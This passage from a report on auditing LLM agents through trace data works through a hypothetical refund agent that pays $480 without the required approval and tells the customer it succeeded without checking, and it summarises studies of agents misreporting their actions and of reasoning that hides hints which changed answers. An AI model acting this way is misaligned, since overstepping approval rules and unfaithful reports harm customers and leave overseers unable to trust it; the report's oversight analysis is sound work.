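In the refund run, no two calls overlap and there are no gaps. Working backwards from chat 4 leads through all seven calls, so the critical path is the entire run, and a second saved anywhere is a second saved overall. Model calls take 38.68 of the 48 seconds, or about 81%, and the three tools take the other 9.32. The possible improvements follow directly:

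| Change, with everything else the same | Time saved (s) | New total (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Make every model call twice as fast | 19.34 | 28.66 |
| Keep a copy of the refund policy, so that the search takes almost no time | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| Run get_orders and search_policy at the same time | 1.2 | 46.8 |
| Make issue_refund ten times faster | 0.11 | 47.89 |

The model is the main cause of the run's slowness, and the policy search is the only tool worth speeding up. The longest single call is chat 2, at 14 seconds. About 550 of its 610 output tokens were probably reasoning, which would have taken about 12.6 seconds at a steady output rate. Asking the model to reason less would therefore be a sensible way to speed up the run.

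The same reader would be right to ignore the refund, which takes 0.12 seconds, or 0.25% of the run. Its bar is 3 pixels wide, and in a ten-minute run it would be a quarter of a pixel wide. The refund paid out $480, but the amount has no effect on the size of the bar.

The chart can't show whether 48 seconds is slow for this agent, because the reader would need timings from other runs to judge that. If the policy search normally takes half a second, it is the unusual part of this run, even though chat 2 has the widest bar.

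### Studies of how engineers use trace views

Davidson, Wall and Mace interviewed six experienced users of distributed tracing at two large internet companies. They interviewed each person twice, for one to two hours each time, and watched them use their own tools in the second interview. Every participant described starting with combined figures for many requests and only later opening individual traces. In many investigations, they never opened an individual trace. When they did, they usually wanted to test a specific idea, or to find out which service was at fault and which team to contact. The participants did not rely much on traces to find the faulty code.

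The tools didn't suit this way of working. They were designed for exploring a trace freely, so people who already knew what they wanted resorted to the browser's text search. Participants complained that the screen was full of data they didn't need, while useful details were several clicks away. To compare two traces, they looked back and forth between two browser windows. They also needed a good idea of what a normal trace looked like before they could spot an odd one, which made the charts especially hard for beginners.

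Davidson and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the waterfall's design, although it is the standard view. Their own evidence is limited because it comes from only six people, four of whom built or maintained tracing tools. But those four probably knew the charts well, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their difficulties.

This may be partly because researchers who build such tools seldom study the people who will use them. In *I Don't Know What You Did Last Summer*, Davidson and Mace surveyed 822 recent papers on computer systems and found that in most of the papers with tools for human users, the researchers neither considered nor explained the human-facing parts.

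Controlled tests of charts like these are rare. *Design and Evaluation of Scalable Representations of Communication in Gantt Charts* (2021) tested how well people with general computing experience could recognise patterns of communication between parts of a large parallel program in Gantt charts, which show bars along a time axis. With charts that showed every row, participants were right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The charts came from high-performance computing and were far more crowded than the refund run's eight rows, so the result raises more concern about large traces, such as those from many agents working together, than about small ones.

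### TraVista and the missing comparison

Anand, Stolet and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregate-Driven Trace Visualizations for Performance Debugging*, tried to add the missing context without giving up the waterfall. Their tool, TraVista, surrounds the chart for one trace with information from all the others:

- A small histogram for each operation shows how long it usually takes, with this trace's value highlighted.
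- Marks within each bar show logged events, and rare events are darker.
- Lines between the bars show which operation called which, and unusual calls have thinner lines.
- Small bumps along each bar show how busy the machine's process was with other requests.

The paper works through a slow request to publish a post on a test social network. The histogram for the operation that writes to the user's timeline shows that this write took far longer than usual, which leads to the real cause, a delay in a cache. For the refund run, a histogram for search_policy would show whether eight seconds is normal.

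The evaluation measured only the software's speed. Anand, Stolet and colleagues loaded 22,286 traces and found that preparing each one took about a millisecond, but the time to load the comparison data grew in proportion to the number of traces. They planned a study with people who used Jaeger at work, but the paper gives no evidence on whether TraVista helps people find problems faster or more accurately. *Enhancing Trace Visualizations for Microservices Performance Analysis* (2023), which proposes another way to view many requests together, also leaves testing its effectiveness to later studies.

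TraVista compared each trace with a fixed set of others, and Jaeger's maintainers would not add its charts to Jaeger unless users could choose the set. Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report this in *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* and present a system that builds the comparison group on demand, for example from all successful requests to the same service. They also note that the plain waterfall is still the most popular view and still does not show whether a trace is normal.

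### Sridharan's criticism and the replies

Cindy Sridharan, an engineer who writes about distributed systems, made the best-known criticism of tools that centre on a view of one trace. When explaining its own design, Slack, the workplace messaging company, summarised the argument that reading traces this way may not justify the effort of building a tracing system. Container Solutions' *Distributed Tracing Is Powerful but Also Effectively D.O.A* quotes a remark that Sridharan passed on in June 2018, that very few developers used tracing at each company that had introduced it. The remark is hearsay, but Uber's engineers had similar complaints about Jaeger. They could open only one trace at a time, a few traces were not enough for a reliable conclusion, and some traces were too complicated for anyone to understand. The average trace at Uber had 112 spans, and the largest had 275,000.

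Luu agrees with Sridharan and describes what went wrong at Twitter. An engineer could choose a service, get a list of its most recent traces and click on one, but had no way to tell whether that trace was typical. Very large traces didn't open at all. In response, Twitter put the spans into database tables that engineers could search with SQL. Luu estimates that the tables and related tools took less than two person-years to build, and says the tables alone made tracing pay for itself.

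Slack also made its spans searchable with SQL by storing each one as a row in a table, and it kept the waterfall. An engineer can query the database for a representative trace of a certain kind of request and then open it. Uber's CRISP merges the critical paths from many traces into a flame graph of Gregg's original type, and developers can similarly go from its summaries to an individual trace in Jaeger.

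Merging can hide how delays are spread across requests. Eaton and colleagues give the example of one component that always adds 5 milliseconds and another that adds 500 milliseconds to one request in a hundred. Both average 5 milliseconds, so they look the same in a merged chart, but an engineer would need to treat them very differently.

Some replies blame other parts of the system. Honeycomb's *Ask Miss O11y* agrees that early waterfalls were hard to read but equally blames heavy sampling, which left few traces of the slowest requests. Honeycomb sells a tracing product, so it has an interest in presenting these as problems of the past. Luu, who had no such product to sell, also gives the old interface some credit, because engineers at Twitter used it to solve production problems.

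These critics were thinking of engineers with a slow service and millions of traces to choose from. A reviewer investigating one disputed refund already knows which trace to open, so the waterfall is a better starting point for them. The lack of comparison still matters, because other refund runs might show that the agent usually asks for approval, a step missing from this run. A tool could detect that difference from span names, without any captured text.

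## Judging an agent's decisions from span data

To judge whether the shop's agent should have paid the refund, a reviewer has to ask six questions about each important decision. Knowing where the 48 seconds went isn't enough. The table matches the questions to OpenTelemetry's fields for runs with content capture on.

| Question | Where to look | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What had the agent seen? | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.system_instructions` on the chat span | Which parts of the text affected the choice, and whether they were true and up to date |
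| What else could it have done? | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` on the chat span | Which alternatives the model weighed, if any |
| Why did it choose as it did? | `gen_ai.output.messages`, including any reasoning | Whether the written reason was the real one |
| Did it have permission? | System instructions, policy text in tool results, and any approval span | Whether the approver had the authority and knew the facts |
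| What changed in the world? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` on the tool span | Whether the effect matches the tool's report, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Did it check the result? | Later tool spans and chat spans | Whether the check could have caught the mistake |

OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Without these definitions, a reviewer might blame an agent for not asking a manager when it had no tool to do so. None of the refund agent's three tools requests an approval, but the agent could still have stopped and told the customer that a manager had to approve the refund, since that takes only a message.

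Proposals for new agent platforms describe similar gaps in span data. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a span for a call to an outside service need not identify the human objective, the alternatives, the policy decision, the delegated authority or the sources of context. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that an agent's trace should reconstruct the path of a decision, whereas cloud tracing in the style of Dapper reconstructs the path of a request.

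### Short calls with serious effects

The refund takes up 0.25% of the waterfall because a bar's width shows duration. No standard span field marks a $480 payment as more important than a policy search. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) proposes classifying tool calls as reversible, compensable (a second action can make up for the first) or irreversible, and requiring extra authorisation for irreversible calls. A developer could store the category as a custom attribute on each tool span, and a viewing tool could then list irreversible calls first, regardless of duration.

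The category often depends on the tool's arguments as well as the tool. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard that matches many records. The same tool would do far less harm with a single record number. For issue_refund, the most useful custom attribute is the amount, since a $48 refund and a $480 refund use the same tool and take about the same time.

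### Status and correctness

A span's status has three possible values. "Unset" is the default, "Error" means the operation contains an error, and "Ok" means a developer or operator has validated it as successful. In OpenTelemetry, instrumentation libraries should not set "Ok" unless configured to. The unset status on issue_refund therefore means only that no error was recorded.

Steinder and Franke also point out that an agent's plan can be wrong even if every call returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful web request. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated shop that went ahead with a purchase over the price limit without checking the price against it. A shop's purchase tool would not normally report an error in such a case, because it did what the agent asked.

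Setting "Ok" more often could hide errors. "Ok" overrides "Error", whichever is set first, and under OpenTelemetry's rules, analysis tools should suppress errors on spans marked "Ok". If the shop's program set "Ok" as soon as the payment went through, a check that ran a moment later could not change the span's status to "Error". Nothing may change a span's status after the span ends.

The evaluation event suits later judgements better because a reviewer can add it as a separate record days afterwards, without changing the span. But it only records that the payment was wrong. If issue_refund had required an approval number for refunds over $100, the call would have failed, the span would have had an error status, and the shop would not have paid the $480.

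### Containment and information flow

OpenTelemetry's tracing specification describes parent and child spans as "causally related operations". *A²E* (2026), which presents an auditing tool built on such spans, argues that this structure closely matches how agents work and that a trace records the causal organisation of a run. This holds for calls, since invoke_agent did start chat 2, but it holds less well for the information passed between steps. All seven steps in the refund run have the same parent, and the parent pointers would be the same even if chat 2 had never received the list of orders.

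*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes several relations that can all be called "causal". The table applies five of them to the refund run.

| Relation | In the refund run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Chat 2 received the list of orders | Read the captured input |
| Derivation | The $480 in the refund call came from the price of order 5502 | Compare the two texts |
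| Dependence | With a different choice in chat 2, the agent would have refunded a different order | Change the choice and rerun the later steps |
| Support | The customer's complaint is a reason to refund $48 | Read the complaint and judge |
| Contradiction | The complaint about $48 conflicts with choosing a $480 order | Read both and judge |

Use is easy to record but covers too much, because it includes everything in the model's input, most of which the model may ignore. Dependence matters most for assigning blame, but an ordinary log doesn't record it. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that a subagent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The order of events doesn't prove dependence either. Dependence also doesn't imply support, since a false record can cause an action without being a good reason for it.

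Span links can fill part of this gap. A developer could link issue_refund to chat 2 and add an attribute to the link saying that the model chose the order there. Automatic instrumentation can't do this, because it has access to what the model received but not to which part mattered. It could link each model call to every earlier step in its input, which would add 12 links to the refund run. In a run with 100 model calls and one tool call between each pair, the number would be:

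2 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 9,900 links

Nearly all of them would repeat what the order of the steps already shows.

A reviewer can test dependence for one model call by sending its captured input to the same model again. Rerunning chat 2 moves no money, because the model only requests tool calls and a separate program carries them out. A single rerun proves little, since a model can respond differently to the same input. But if the model picked order 5502 in 14 of 20 reruns, and in only one of 20 after the reviewer reversed the list, that would be good evidence that it tends to pick whichever order comes last. The test requires the full input and the same model version and settings.

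### Choices inside chat spans

OpenTelemetry defines a chat span as a model call that "generates a response or requests a tool call". It has no separate field or record for a choice the model makes during that call. In chat 2, the model stated its choice of order 5502 in its reply and requested only the search_policy tool. A reviewer who listed every tool call with its arguments would not see this choice until the refund. If the model had not stated the choice in its reply, the trace would not show whether it chose the order in chat 2 or chat 3.

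Custom attributes can at least show where in the workflow an agent made a choice. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds attributes for the workflow phase, the agent responsible and that agent's step number. These would help a reviewer find the right part of a long run, but they don't describe what the agent decided. The software vendor TrueFoundry notes that the newer OpenTelemetry conventions also include a "plan" operation, which can give a plan its own span. However, an agent may depart from its plan, and the refund agent never made a separate one.

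In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026), two engineers at Oracle, go further and propose that an agent fill in separate fields at every step for why it acted, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. These fields would distinguish runs whose tool calls are identical. In their example, an agent investigating a database fault checks the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database. It does this in one run because it is working through each layer of the system in turn, and in another because the error message contains "TNS", which points to a connection problem. They accept that developers can already put such notes in custom attributes, but each team would do it differently, which makes runs hard to compare.

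The agent writes these fields itself, so they can be wrong. In Vispute and Kadam's deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Their design therefore compares the agent's account with independent logs of tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and scores the match from 0 to 1. The score can reveal a false report of what the agent did, but not a false reason for doing it. Vispute and Kadam have not yet tested the design across a wide range of work.

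### Errors that surface later

In an example from Steinder and Franke, an agent reads an out-of-date memory record at step 3, which causes a visible failure at step 18. Every step in between may have been reasonable given what the agent had received. A reviewer who blamed the last model call before the failure would miss the cause.

A better method is to follow the wrong value back to the earliest span that contains it. If that step produced the value, the error began there. Otherwise the step received it, and the reviewer has to find the source, which may be in another run. A span link can point to a different trace, so a developer could link each memory read to the step that wrote the record. The link is useless if the older trace no longer exists. Steinder and Franke also want traces to show how fresh a memory record was, and a custom attribute recording when it was written would do that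 with little overhead.

Scoring each step can narrow the search, but only if the evaluator has the right evidence. An evaluator that read only step 18 might reasonably pass it, since the agent acted sensibly on the record it had. To catch the error at step 3, the evaluator would need the current version of the record to compare with the old one.

### Permission and approval records

A successful tool call shows only that the agent had technical access to the tool. The refund tool accepted the agent's call, but the shop's policy also required someone's approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* cites research showing that different assignments of authority can leave identical logs.

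Some traces do record permission. The Claude Agent SDK has a span for time spent waiting for permission. The Langfuse traces behind *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) have separate spans for the decisions of guardrails, which are automatic checks on an agent's behaviour. Vispute and Kadam propose recording a chain of authority at the start of every run. In their example, the chain leads from an automatic trigger to an on-call team to the agent, and it limits the agent to reading monitoring data about payments.

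An approval record shows that an action was authorized only if it matches that action. Suppose a manager read the customer's complaint and approved "the refund for the double charge", expecting to pay $48. An approval span would come just before issue_refund, and the waterfall would look correct, but the manager never agreed to pay $480. The record needs to name the approver, the order and the amount. Ideally it also includes the tool call's identifier, so that an approval for one payment can't be mistaken for approval of another. Even then, the record can't show how carefully the manager read the request.

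### An audit of the refund run

With the text captured, the quickest way to audit the refund run is to start from the payment and work backwards:

1. **issue_refund.** The arguments are order 5502 and $480, but the customer asked for $48. The call's identifier is call_3.
2. **Chat 3.** The output contains call_3, so this is the model call that asked for the payment. Its input already includes an earlier message choosing order 5502, so the mistake began before this point.
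3. **Chat 2.** The input contains the complaint about $48 and both orders, 5501 for $48 and 5502 for $480. The output picks 5502. The model had what it needed to choose correctly and made the wrong choice, 19.8 seconds before the refund began.
4. **get_orders.** The result matches the list in chat 2's input, so the program did not garble the orders on the way to the model.
5. **search_policy.** The result says that refunds above $100 need approval. Chat 3 received this rule and asked for the $480 anyway, and no approval appears before the payment. This is the second fault.

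The reviewer has opened five of the eight spans. A sixth, chat 4, shows that the agent didn't look up the order or the payment again before telling the customer the refund had gone through. If short of time, the reviewer could find both faults in chat 3 alone, because its input repeats the complaint, the orders, the wrong choice and the policy. The separate tool spans are still worth opening to confirm what the tools returned.

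The right choice in chat 2 would have prevented both faults, because a $48 refund would not have needed approval. A manager who saw the complaint next to a request for $480 would probably also have noticed the wrong order. The missing approval is the better fault to fix first, because the shop can enforce approval in the refund tool's code but can't guarantee that a model will always read a list correctly. The shop is also partly to blame for the missing approval, because it gave the agent a tool that pays any amount and no way to ask for approval.

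The agent also read nothing that confirmed the shop had charged the customer twice, because the get_orders result has one price for each order and no list of charges. Even a refund of $48 would have relied on the customer's word. Some shops might accept that for small sums.

The next table compares this audit with one that has no captured text.

| Question | With captured text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
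| What had the agent seen? | The complaint, both orders and, by chat 3, the $100 rule | Chat 2 had 1,850 input tokens |
| What else could it have done? | Refund order 5501, or say that a manager had to approve the refund | Only the names of the tools it used |
| Why did it choose as it did? | One sentence that picks order 5502 | Chat 2 had 610 output tokens |
| Did it have permission? | It needed approval, and the trace contains none | There is no approval span, but also no amount to show whether it needed one |
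| What changed in the world? | The shop refunded $480 on order 5502 | The refund tool ran for 0.12 seconds without an error |
| Did it check the result? | No, it went straight to telling the customer | No tool call follows the refund |

Without the text, the agent appears careful because it looked up the customer's orders and consulted the refund policy before paying. The payment ledger would show the $480 and the customer's message would show the $48, but neither would show whether the model, the order system or the refund tool caused the mistake.

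As a middle option, a shop that doesn't want to store customers' messages in its traces could add the order number, the amount and an approval number to issue_refund as custom attributes. A reviewer who knew the policy would then see at once that the approval was missing, but still couldn't see the wrong choice in chat 2.

### Displayed reasoning as evidence

If the trace includes the model's reasoning, a reviewer will look there for the reason behind a choice. That reasoning is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a cue to the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

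*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with several kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Across 41,832 runs, a text hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The rate also varied by hint. Models acknowledged a hint based on unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

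These percentages are approximate. Another model judged whether each piece of reasoning acknowledged the hint, and a second automatic method gave an overall figure of 82.6% for the same cases. Young did not check either method against human labels. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The agent's message to the customer in chat 4 is therefore probably a poorer guide to its motives than its reasoning would be.

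An agent gets much of its information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built 5,100 test prompts, nearly all containing a cue about the user's preferences, such as political views. The same cue appeared in the user's message in some prompts and in a tool result in others. For the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it.

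On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking models to name their sources narrowed a related gap on seven models and widened it on four. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls, so the models had not chosen to look up the information, and the tests were about opinions. These tests don't show how often reasoning omits a fact such as an order's price.

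Other experiments show that reasoning text can strongly affect what an agent does. *Agentic Critical Training* inserted a plausible but wrong reason into 400 choices between two actions, and the original model took the action that reason supported 81.75% of the time. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents a file's lock state and later reversed it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the old state, moving the currently locked file in 17 pairs of cases and the currently unlocked one in 4. After reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing the reasoning changed which action the agent preferred, though that preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended.

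These results are compatible with the faithfulness studies. A model can act on the reasons it writes down and still leave out something that shaped them. A reviewer can therefore learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it omits. If the model wrote in chat 3 that the refund needed approval but the customer seemed upset, the reviewer would have good grounds to think it had noticed the rule. If it never mentioned the rule, it might have overlooked it or knowingly ignored it. In either case, the reviewer should check any orders, amounts and rules in the reasoning against the tool spans.

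### Evaluation as a separate layer

Nobody designed spans to judge correctness, which is a fair defense of them. Dapper's builders wanted to know which service was slow. According to NHIMG, which offers training on the identities that software uses, OpenTelemetry's conventions help a team find out what happened and where, but not whether the output was safe, compliant or correct. Vispute and Kadam propose a new kind of record, but they still call the existing tools excellent at their intended purposes.

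Keeping the verdict separate from the record means that if the shop lowers its approval limit to $50, it can apply the new limit to old traces without changing them. It also lets two reviewers attach different verdicts to the same refund, and the program that ran the agent doesn't have to evaluate the agent's decisions.

The objection is convincing about verdicts, but an evaluator still depends on what the program recorded during the run. Two simple rules would have caught the refund: the agent must not refund more than the customer requested, and any refund above $100 must have an approval number. Ordinary code could apply both rules without a model as judge, but it would need the amount requested, the amount paid and the approval number, none of which an OpenTelemetry span for issue_refund contains by default.

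## When to use a transcript, a turn-based timeline or a waterfall

The audit of the refund run relied on the text in the spans and the order of the steps. It made little use of durations, which a waterfall shows most prominently. Several newer viewers arrange the recorded run by conversation, agent or turn. A turn is one model response and the resulting tool calls.

### Laminar's transcript view

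Laminar, a company with an open-source tool for tracing agents, shows every trace as a transcript unless the user picks another view. A transcript presents the run as text in order, from top to bottom. According to Laminar's *Viewing traces*, the software derives it from ordinary spans as follows:

1. It finds the agent's task in the system and user messages and puts it at the top.
2. It lists the model calls and tool calls beneath, each with a one-line preview.
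3. It leaves out spans that exist only to hold other spans.
4. It folds all of a subagent's spans into one card, which shows the subagent's name, duration, cost, instructions and the beginning of its final message. Clicking on the card opens it in place.

For the refund run, the reviewer would see the customer's complaint followed by seven rows. The issue_refund call, whose bar is 3 pixels wide in the waterfall, would get as much space as the policy search. But the preview of a tool call shows only its first argument or result, so the row might show the order number, 5502, but not the $480.

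Laminar's *Agent traces aren't backend traces. Stop reading them like they are* (2026) argues for the transcript using the example of an agent that investigates a rise in checkout errors. The agent starts three subagents at once to study the logs, the metrics and the recent software releases. A tree mixes the subagents' steps in a long list of similar rows, while the transcript shows one card for each subagent. Laminar says the transcript is the only layout that works for runs with six to ten subagents, but it doesn't report any test against other layouts.

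The transcript also places the model's reasoning directly above the tool call that followed. Laminar says this is nearly always where an engineer finds out why the agent called the tool. That requires the trace to contain the reasoning, which many traces don't, and the reasoning to be faithful. The transcript also requires content capture. With default settings, the Claude Agent SDK's spans contain no task, reply or tool arguments to display.

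Laminar keeps the tree for checking how spans are nested. Users can also open a strip of bars along a time axis above the transcript to see which subagents ran in parallel. Dragging across part of the strip limits the transcript to that period.

### Honeycomb's Agent Timeline

Honeycomb's view starts from a conversation, which may include several traces. According to Honeycomb's *Agent Timeline*, the tool gathers generative AI spans with the same conversation identifier and groups them by agent. Within each group, it separates agent invocations, model calls and tool calls. This grouping differs from that of a standard trace waterfall, but the spans still appear on a time axis.

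Agent Timeline's grouping helps when a customer's complaint, refund request and later question about when the money will arrive are in separate traces. A waterfall shows one trace at a time, but Agent Timeline shows all three, so the reviewer can see the complaint that led to the refund.

Honeycomb's *Agent Timeline* (2026), posted the week after the product of that name was introduced in May, describes a scenario in which an engineer needs 40 minutes to work out why an agent stopped halfway through a refund. The agent had made six calls to a payments service that limits requests, and it gave up after the error messages filled its context. The post claims that the same investigation would take five minutes with Agent Timeline. Both times come from the seller's scenario and were not measured.

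The engineer in the scenario saves time with the "Show Failures Only" button, which hides every span without an error. In the run that refunded $480, the button would hide every span, because every call succeeded. Honeycomb also says, without giving figures, that the model is rarely the root cause of an agent's failure, but in the refund run the model chose the wrong order.

Honeycomb's guide, *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline*, says that developers have to specify where a conversation begins and which agent is acting, because automatic instrumentation can't work out either. They also have to pass the conversation identifier on to any database query or background job that a tool call sets off. A span without an agent name appears under "Unknown". The company's announcement, *Agent Timeline Is Now Generally Available*, nonetheless tells customers who use OpenTelemetry that they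 don't need to change their instrumentation.

Honeycomb advises against sampling this data. If sampling had removed the trace with the refund, the timeline would go straight from the customer's complaint to the question about when the money would arrive.

### Timelines that count turns

A turn-based timeline gives every turn the same width, however long it took. The refund run has four turns, so each would fill a quarter of the timeline. If the policy search had taken ten minutes instead of eight seconds, its turn would fill 96% of a waterfall but still a quarter of the timeline.

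*Agent ATO* (2026) draws coding-agent runs in a similar way, with one rectangle per interaction. Separate rows highlight the interactions in which the agent was exploring, reading, writing or running code. A graph below separates the tokens the model wrote from those tools returned. *Atlas* (2026) arranges turns as a tree with the research goal at the top. Its branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why it ruled any out. A tree of spans can't show a rejected option, because the agent never made a call for it.

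Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open-source software in October 2026, combines a turn-based timeline with labels written by language models (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026, *Transect*). It reads evaluation transcripts from Inspect, the Institute's framework for testing AI models, and from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Other formats, including OpenTelemetry traces, need an adapter.

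The analyst first writes a configuration for a family of similar evaluations. It describes the task and lists the activities that the labels should distinguish. Transect then numbers the model's outputs in order and runs two kinds of program, called scanners, over the transcript:

| | Structural scanners | Judged scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Extract recorded facts without calling a model | Ask one or more language models to classify the agent's behaviour |
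| Examples | Tokens used in each turn, messages from a human operator, and compactions of the agent's context | The phase of work that a turn belongs to, and the kind of task given to each subagent |
| Main weakness | Can find only what the log contains | Labels can be wrong |

The report aligns all these results by turn, and a reviewer can click a label or event to open the transcript. The turn axis does not show how much time passed or whether two agents worked at once.

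### A run of almost 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on a run from CRUX, a project that tests whether agents can do open-ended research. The agent receives a brief based on a finished but unpublished human paper and has to produce its own paper. In this run, the brief asked for a way to detect, without access to the correct answers, when a change in incoming data would make a certain type of model less accurate.

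The main agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls and started subagents 79 times. A human operator sent it 57 messages, and its context was compacted eight times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from subagents. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them all.

With the layers side by side, the run's overall course is visible. It opened with a long period of setup, when the operator was mostly helping with permissions. Most of the early reading of other research came after that. The agent then alternated between building tests and running them, and spent the last part writing and reviewing its paper. The token counts show how uneven the effort was:

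| Activity | Tokens | Share of 14.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the paper | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.15% |

The 14.5 million "new-work" tokens include new text that the models read as well as text they wrote, so the total is higher than the number of tokens generated.

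The labels are consistent with this. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled 56 as reflecting on progress, 27 as interpreting evidence, two as forming a hypothesis and none as designing an analysis. Both hypothesis labels came when the agent was handing a subagent theoretical work on a method it had already proposed.

Pilditch and colleagues caution that the agent may have done little to develop new ideas, or that the scanner may have missed ideas that came up during other work because each output got only one main label. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although subagents did most of the work.

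The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. It labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 82% of them. Nobody compared the labels with human ones, so their accuracy is unknown.

Another scanner traced which agents read files that other agents had written. It produced 922 records, two-thirds of them for files in the folder that held the paper. In one record, a subagent opened a review of the paper after being told to fix five major and four minor problems, but the record doesn't show whether it fixed any of them. The purpose was unclear in 558 records (61%).

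Some of the patterns may be coincidences. The run had a new phase about every four and a half outputs (129 phases in 580 outputs), so many operator messages would have had one soon after them anyway. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the operator was steering the agent.

Pilditch and colleagues got a more concrete finding by checking outside the transcript. They looked up the references in both papers and could not confirm 18 of the 46 in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human-written one. An unconfirmed reference may still be real, but a reviewer would have far more checking to do on the agent's paper.

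The demonstration shows what an analyst can notice with such a report, but it did not measure whether reviewers using Transect work faster, miss less or make better decisions.

### Changing the view or changing the record

Laminar argues that the spans are fine but people are reading them in the wrong layout. Honeycomb largely agrees, since it keeps OpenTelemetry's spans and groups them differently. Both companies sell viewers, so their claims need outside support, and two small academic studies provide some.

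In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues asked eight people questions about agent runs. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for another, and half started with each interface. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low score accounts for part of that gap.

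*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The tool draws a coding agent's run as a graph coloured by phase and merges repeated actions into one node. Five people searched sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the graph and 2 of 25 with a command-line viewer. However, everyone used the command-line viewer first, and the tasks suited a visual search.

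These studies suggest that layout matters even when the underlying record stays the same. They don't show that a transcript is better than a waterfall, because neither used a waterfall for comparison. The command-line viewer in the second study showed the runs as text, so its poor result also suggests that scrolling through long transcripts can be a problem. None of the Graphectory tasks involved judging whether an agent's decision was sound.

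The opposing argument is that no layout can show relations that the record lacks. Vispute and Kadam apply this argument even to traces that include the full text of every model response. They argue that a model may not state its reason for a call, and may mix the conclusion it drew from a result with plans and hedges. Different models also express the same reasoning differently. A person might be able to interpret one run, but a company that wants to know how often its agent changes plan after the first step needs the same fields in every run, such as the self-reported fields Vispute and Kadam propose.

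Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two graphs of a run. One shows the steps the run took, and the other shows which evidence supports which claims. Two runs can take different steps and rely on the same evidence, so a reviewer can't reconstruct the steps from the evidence graph. The graph of steps doesn't establish which evidence supports a claim, so redrawing its parent links as a transcript doesn't add that information.

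Some researchers try to infer missing relations from existing logs. *AgentTrace* (2026) adds links for consecutive actions by the same agent, for messages between agents, and for data that one action produces and another uses. *AgentTrails* (2026) infers dependencies from the structure and meaning of a trace. In the refund run, such software could match "5502" in the get_orders result with the same number in the refund call. That would show where the order number came from, but not why the model used it instead of 5501. Matching can also produce false links when the same number appears in two unrelated places.

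Laminar's side has the better argument for reviewing a single run whose full text was recorded. The refund audit found both faults in ordinary spans, and a transcript would have made them quicker to find. The other side is right when a fact was never recorded or when a company wants to compare thousands of runs. Transect's demonstration illustrates that a better view cannot show what was not recorded. To explain more of the file exchanges, Pilditch and colleagues ask for agent software to record what each read returned, which version of the file it was, and what subagents sent back.

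### Steps that cards and labels can hide

Folding and labelling save time by giving reviewers less to read, but reviewers may skip the step that matters. Suppose the shop's main agent delegates the refund to a subagent. The folded card would show the instruction, "Refund the duplicate charge", and the final message saying that the refund had gone through. Both look fine, and the reviewer would see the $480 only by opening the card.

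An accurate label can still mislead a reviewer. If the shop's categories were "find order", "check policy", "pay refund" and "reply", a judge would probably label the second turn "check policy", because the model called search_policy. But the model also chose the wrong order in that turn. The judge could give the same label five times out of five, and a reviewer looking for the mistake would still have no reason to stop there.

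Transect's built-in labels have further limitations, which its paper documents:

- By default, the judge sees at most 300 characters of a turn's message and 300 of its reasoning. (The labels in the CRUX demonstration came from custom scanners that read each output in full.)
- Some turns take their label from a neighbouring turn, without a judge having classified them.
- Subagent labels normally describe the request. A subagent that received instructions to survey research but spent its time fixing code would still get the label for surveying research.
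- If an evaluation contains several attempts at a task, Transect picks the earliest successful one unless the analyst chooses otherwise. Someone investigating a failure could open the wrong attempt.

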